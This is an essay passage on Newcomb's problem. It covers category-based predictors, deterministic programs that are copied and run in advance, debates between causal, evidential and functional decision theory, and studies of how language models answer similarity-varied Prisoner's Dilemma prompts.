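*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), by the University of Toronto statistician Radford Neal, describes in detail how a predictor could operate. His more practical design sorts people into groups. In one example, 80 percent of the participants belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. A predictor who forecasts the majority choice in each group correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor can forecast one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one, which gives correct predictions for 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

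To learn how each group behaves, the predictor has to watch people who believe the problem is real, since people may not do what they say they would. Neal suggests deceiving some early participants, perhaps with bribed witnesses, and adjusting the advertised accuracy until it is true. This would be expensive and unethical, but it would not require anything supernatural. Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. There was no such program, but 65 percent took one box. A simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen and tested on the same 40 people.

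He argues that you should take both boxes when the predictor works from categories. The average winnings in his two-group example show why:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Take both boxes | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because 11 in 15 of them come from the smaller group, where every box is full. But within each group, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more.

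An evidential theorist who doesn't know her group takes one box. If she learns which group she is in and how the predictor treats it, she can learn nothing more about the box from her choice, and she takes both. She can foresee that she would do this whichever group she turned out to be in. That is uncomfortable for her, since she is taking one box because of a correlation she knows would vanish if she were better informed. Bermúdez, as Gallow reports, thinks that in realistic cases you can always get the relevant information before you choose, so the two theories never really conflict. Neal replies by describing participants who don't have that information. He agrees that someone who knows too much about the predictor's method no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

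The example also helps to answer Wolpert and Benford, who thought that one-boxers and two-boxers assume different links between choice and prediction. Neal objects that their two-box version makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice, so the predictor has no skill. In his own example, the forecast and the choice both depend on the group, just as they both depend on the brain state in Nozick's story.

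Neal doesn't think that categories could make a predictor almost perfect. He argues that this would require simulating each participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious, and participants could not tell whether they were simulated or real. Suppose a causal theorist thinks the two are equally likely and wants the real participant to do well. With Binmore's prizes, dove yields 2 more than hawk if she is the simulation, because the predictor then fills the box, and hawk yields 1 more than dove if she is the real participant. Dove is better by 0.5 on average, so she takes one box. If she is sure that she is the real participant, she takes both.

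## When the chooser is a computer program

Anyone with a program's code can run it in advance, which nobody can yet do with a person. People who apply decision theory to AI agents therefore tend to treat Newcomb's predictor as coherent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, perhaps a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the two always produce the same action. Neal agrees that an AI on an ordinary digital computer could face a perfect predictor, but he sets the case aside because he thinks Newcomb's problem is about how humans should decide.

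### Running the program twice

Suppose a deterministic program takes Alice's place. Its output depends only on its code and its input, and the input describes the boxes and the rules. Events happen in this order:

1. Someone settles the code and the input.
2. Bob copies both and runs the copy.
3. Bob fills the closed box if the copy returns "one box", and otherwise leaves it empty.
4. The original program runs, and its output determines which boxes it gets.

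Both runs are the same calculation, so they give the same result and Bob's forecast is right. Nothing has to travel backwards in time. But Bob must copy everything that could affect the output. If the program can read a clock, it might return "one box" at noon, when Bob runs the copy, and "both boxes" an hour later. Neal's version avoids this by putting the program in an artificial environment, with no video from outside, that the predictor can also copy.

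Bob can have a copy of a program, but copying a person is much harder. Neal points out that quantum mechanics forbids a perfect duplicate, and that nobody knows whether a less exact one would make the same choices. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that predicting someone reliably is a "you-complete" problem, because the predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you.

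Two of Binmore's three requirements clearly hold. The program runs after Bob has acted, and Bob knows its output because he has already obtained it from the copy. The third requirement, that the program has more than one choice, is disputed. Given this input, the code returns the same answer in every possible world. So even Fourny's contingent free choice, which requires only that each option be taken in some possible world, holds only if a machine running different code still counts as the same chooser.

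In an everyday sense, though, programs do choose. A chess program scores the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. A rival with the same program could predict the move, but the move still results from a comparison, and a different position would have led to a different move. A program that works out its winnings from one box and from both has more than one choice in this sense, but it lacks the kind of choice a game tree requires, in which its move can vary while Bob's stays the same. Binmore can fairly say that the example is not a game in which the program is a player. But someone could build the setup, so the sequence of events is not contradictory.

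### When a correct prediction exists

Let *x* be Bob's prediction. If the box is closed, the program's output doesn't depend on *x*. It is some constant *c*, and Bob is right if he predicts *c*. If the box is transparent, the program can see what Bob predicted, so its output is a function of the prediction, *f*(*x*). Bob is then right only if

*x* = *f*(*x*)

Some programs leave him no way to satisfy this condition:

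| Program | Output if the box is full | Output if the box is empty | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always takes both | Both boxes | Both boxes | "Both boxes" |
| Does as predicted | One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Does the opposite | Both boxes | One box | None |

The difficulty remains even if Bob is slightly fallible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers a predictor whose box is full in 99 percent of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99 percent of cases where the agent takes both. The program in the last row makes that description false too.

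In that paper's solution, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use, Bob predicts only what the program would do if it saw a full box. This is a constant again, so a correct prediction always exists. The contrary program would take both boxes if it saw the money, so Bob leaves the box empty. The program then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Bob's prediction is correct, although the program never sees a full box.

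Binmore is therefore right that one version of the transparent problem is contradictory. Newcomb's own version avoids the contradiction because the closed box hides the information the program would need to do the opposite of what Bob predicted. A program that tried to work out the prediction for itself and then do the opposite would never return an answer. Bob predicts by running the program, so the program would have to simulate Bob running the program, which would simulate Bob again, and so on. Bob would never finish his prediction either, so the set-up works only for programs that return an answer.

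Randomising is another way to defeat Bob. If the program's answer depends on a fair coin toss that he can't foresee, he will be right half the time whatever he predicts. Most software calculates its random numbers from a starting value that Bob can copy, so the program would need a physical source of noise instead.

Nozick stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects the chooser to randomise. This gives the predictor a third possible forecast, which can be correct, and a program that tosses a coin gets only $500 on average. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to penalising people who use logarithms while deliberating. But the rule stops programs from gaining by randomising. Without it, a program could take one box with a probability of 0.51. If Bob knew this but couldn't foresee the outcome, his best forecast would be "one box", so he would fill the box,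 and the program would win $1,000,490 on average, more than any deterministic program can win from a perfect predictor. Neal also notes that someone who randomises can infer the forecast from her own probabilities, and her final choice then tells her nothing more about the box.

### What the theories recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as rules for maximising the expected value of an outcome, V. The rules differ in what the agent supposes when it considers an action *a*:

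EDT: E(V | act = *a*)

CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*))

FDT: E(V | do(output of the decision procedure = *a*))

The "do" operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on that variable. In CDT, only what the act causes depends on it. In FDT, so does anything else that computes or models the same procedure.

A CDT program takes both boxes because Bob has already filled the closed one or left it empty. He foresaw this, so the program gets $1,000. But a causal theorist who writes the code before Bob copies it can influence his forecast, so she would write a program that takes one box. CDT therefore tells agents to stop using it for predictions that haven't been made yet, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against the theory. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess, accept that rational choices can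 be inconsistent over time in this way.

CDT has a further difficulty with copied programs. The usual causal argument for taking both boxes assumes that the program is certainly the real participant. The copy receives the same input as the original, so if the original makes this assumption, the copy makes it too, and in the copy's case it is false. A causal program that allowed for the possibility that it was the copy could take one box, as in Neal's simulation case.

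For an EDT program, its own output is conclusive evidence of the copy's output. It expects $1 million from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. The calculation fails if the program is certain that it will take both, because taking one then has zero probability and the program can't condition on it. EDT also does badly when the box is transparent. Once the program sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it would take both boxes. Bob can foresee this, so he leaves the box empty.

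Under FDT, the choice fixes the output of both runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 if both are working. If Bob's forecasts are right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff under FDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. FDT recommends taking one box even when the program can see the million, because if the procedure returned "both boxes" on seeing a full box, Bob would probably have left the box empty.

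If the code in fact returns "one box", this reasoning requires supposing that the same code returns "both boxes", which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though some of these must be impossible. They also argue that CDT's suppositions are no better, because they change the agent's physical output while leaving the calculation behind it unchanged, which is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3,159 as the answer to the sum above.

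So a contradiction remains in what the program supposes about the option it will not take. This is much less serious than a contradiction in the story, because the events can still take place even if the chooser has to consider something impossible in order to reject it.

### Schwarz's criticism

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, later published an objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* that resembles Binmore's remark about 2 + 2 = 5. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if an agent using FDT supposes one, it could conclude that the box would be empty, that it would hold a million, or that it would hold "a round square". Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by requiring a graph that already specifies what depends on the procedure, but they don't know how to construct such a graph in general. It is easy for a copied program, since the copy runs the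 same code, but much harder if the predictor reasons about the program without running it.

Schwarz also objects to FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so avoiding it is no longer an option. Likewise, someone who can see the million gets more by taking both boxes. He accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime might build one that refuses blackmail, but he distinguishes the question of what agent to build from the question of what the agent should do. He adds that the engineer could get the same result by making a CDT agent proud or vengeful.

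Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper, which predates Schwarz's post, contains a possible reply based on a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Under CDT and EDT, you should not pay once you are safe, so if you follow either theory she will probably leave you behind. Under FDT you should pay, so she will probably rescue you if you follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had done so. They also argue that the driver is not rewarding irrationality, because she responds to what you will do and not to how you decide.

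This is a strong answer to the complaint that FDT agents fare badly, but a weaker one to the distinction between the engineer and the agent. Schwarz can agree that you are better off being someone who will hand over the money, and still deny that you have a reason to hand it over once you are in the city.

### Who is choosing?

Binmore doesn't discuss copied programs in his pages on Newcomb's problem, so we have to reconstruct his answer. He would probably say that the real chooser is whoever picked the code, and that this person moves first. Bob runs the code and copies its answer, which is the plan *dh* in Binmore's Alice-first tree, so the programmer should pick dove. But the chooser no longer moves after Bob, so one of the three requirements fails and the paradox disappears.

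Binmore's discussion of the "transparent disposition fallacy" in *Game Theory* supports this reading. The fallacy is an argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes that rational people can commit in advance to a way of playing, and that others can tell when they have. Binmore doubts both assumptions, and remarks that if the second were true, actors would be out of a job and poker would be impossible.

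He then grants the assumptions and lets Alice and Bob each choose between two dispositions. JOHN, named after John Wayne, always plays hawk. CLINT, named after Clint Eastwood, plays dove if the other player has also chosen CLINT, and hawk otherwise. Both players therefore play dove if they both choose CLINT, and hawk otherwise. CLINT does better than JOHN against CLINT and equally well against JOHN, so it is a sensible choice. But Binmore says that this makes CLINT rational only in the "Film Star Game", which is not the Prisoner's Dilemma.

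Binmore's doubts about human willpower and body language don't apply to programs, because a program's code can commit it to an answer and running a copy can reveal that answer. But choosing a disposition that others can read is still a different game from choosing an act, as he argues.

For the copied program, Binmore's answer restates FDT's advice more than it refutes it. His programmer and the FDT program reach the same decision and have the same expected winnings. But his answer covers only programmers who anticipated Newcomb's problem, and the programmer may never have thought about it. Someone who writes a general decision-making program doesn't choose what it will do about the boxes, just as someone who writes a chess program doesn't choose its moves. The program has to work that out, and FDT is a proposal for how it should do so.

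FDT also gives advice that no such programmer would want. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows they would make his life miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. An engineer designing the man could not affect what his father had done, so would have no reason to give him this disposition. FDT's recommendation here can't be advice about an earlier move by the man's designer, and it is also much harder to believe.

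Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the programmer's question a formal version. In his model, the agent's decision theory can influence both the prediction and the act, but the act can't influence the prediction. He asks how much people would win on average if a policy-maker made everyone follow a given theory. Let *s* be the small sum and *L* the large one, and let *t* be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the averages are:

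CDT: *s* + *L*(1 − *t* under CDT)

EDT: *L*(1 − *t* under EDT)

CDT does better only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises *t* by less than *s*/*L*, the same ratio as Weber's threshold. When Bob copies the program, *t* rises from 0 to 1, so EDT does much better. If he relies only on facts that the theory doesn't affect, such as age and sex, *t* doesn't change and CDT does better.

The model is consistent because each quantity depends only on earlier ones. But it measures the effect of installing a decision theory in the program before the predictor acts. A causal theorist can accept every figure and still take both boxes when choosing. The model therefore shows which theory an engineer should install, but doesn't settle whether the agent should take one box or both.

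A more radical view is that prediction removes choice. On this view, if someone can forecast your act better than chance, however hard you try to prevent it, you are not free to choose that act, and it makes no sense to ask what you should do. If you are free, you should take both boxes. This goes beyond Binmore, who accepts a consistent game with a fallible predictor. It also rules out too much, since a deterministic chess program would never choose a move, and people would never choose anything if their brains were deterministic. And Bob forecasts that the program will return "one box" because its own calculation leads to that answer, so his forecast doesn't cause it.

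### How language models answer

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine language models on a related problem, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which they varied the stated similarity between the players from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers per model at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. Six models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, and the level at which they first cooperated every time was between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o gave mixed answers throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten answers at 80 percent but in none at 100 percent. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view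 evidential decision theory more favourably. These tendencies may depend heavily on the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats one-boxing as a trait, and uses one instruction that tells a model to show it and another that tells it to prefer both boxes. The models' answers can't settle whether Newcomb's problem is coherent, because a model can also answer a question whose assumptions contradict one another.
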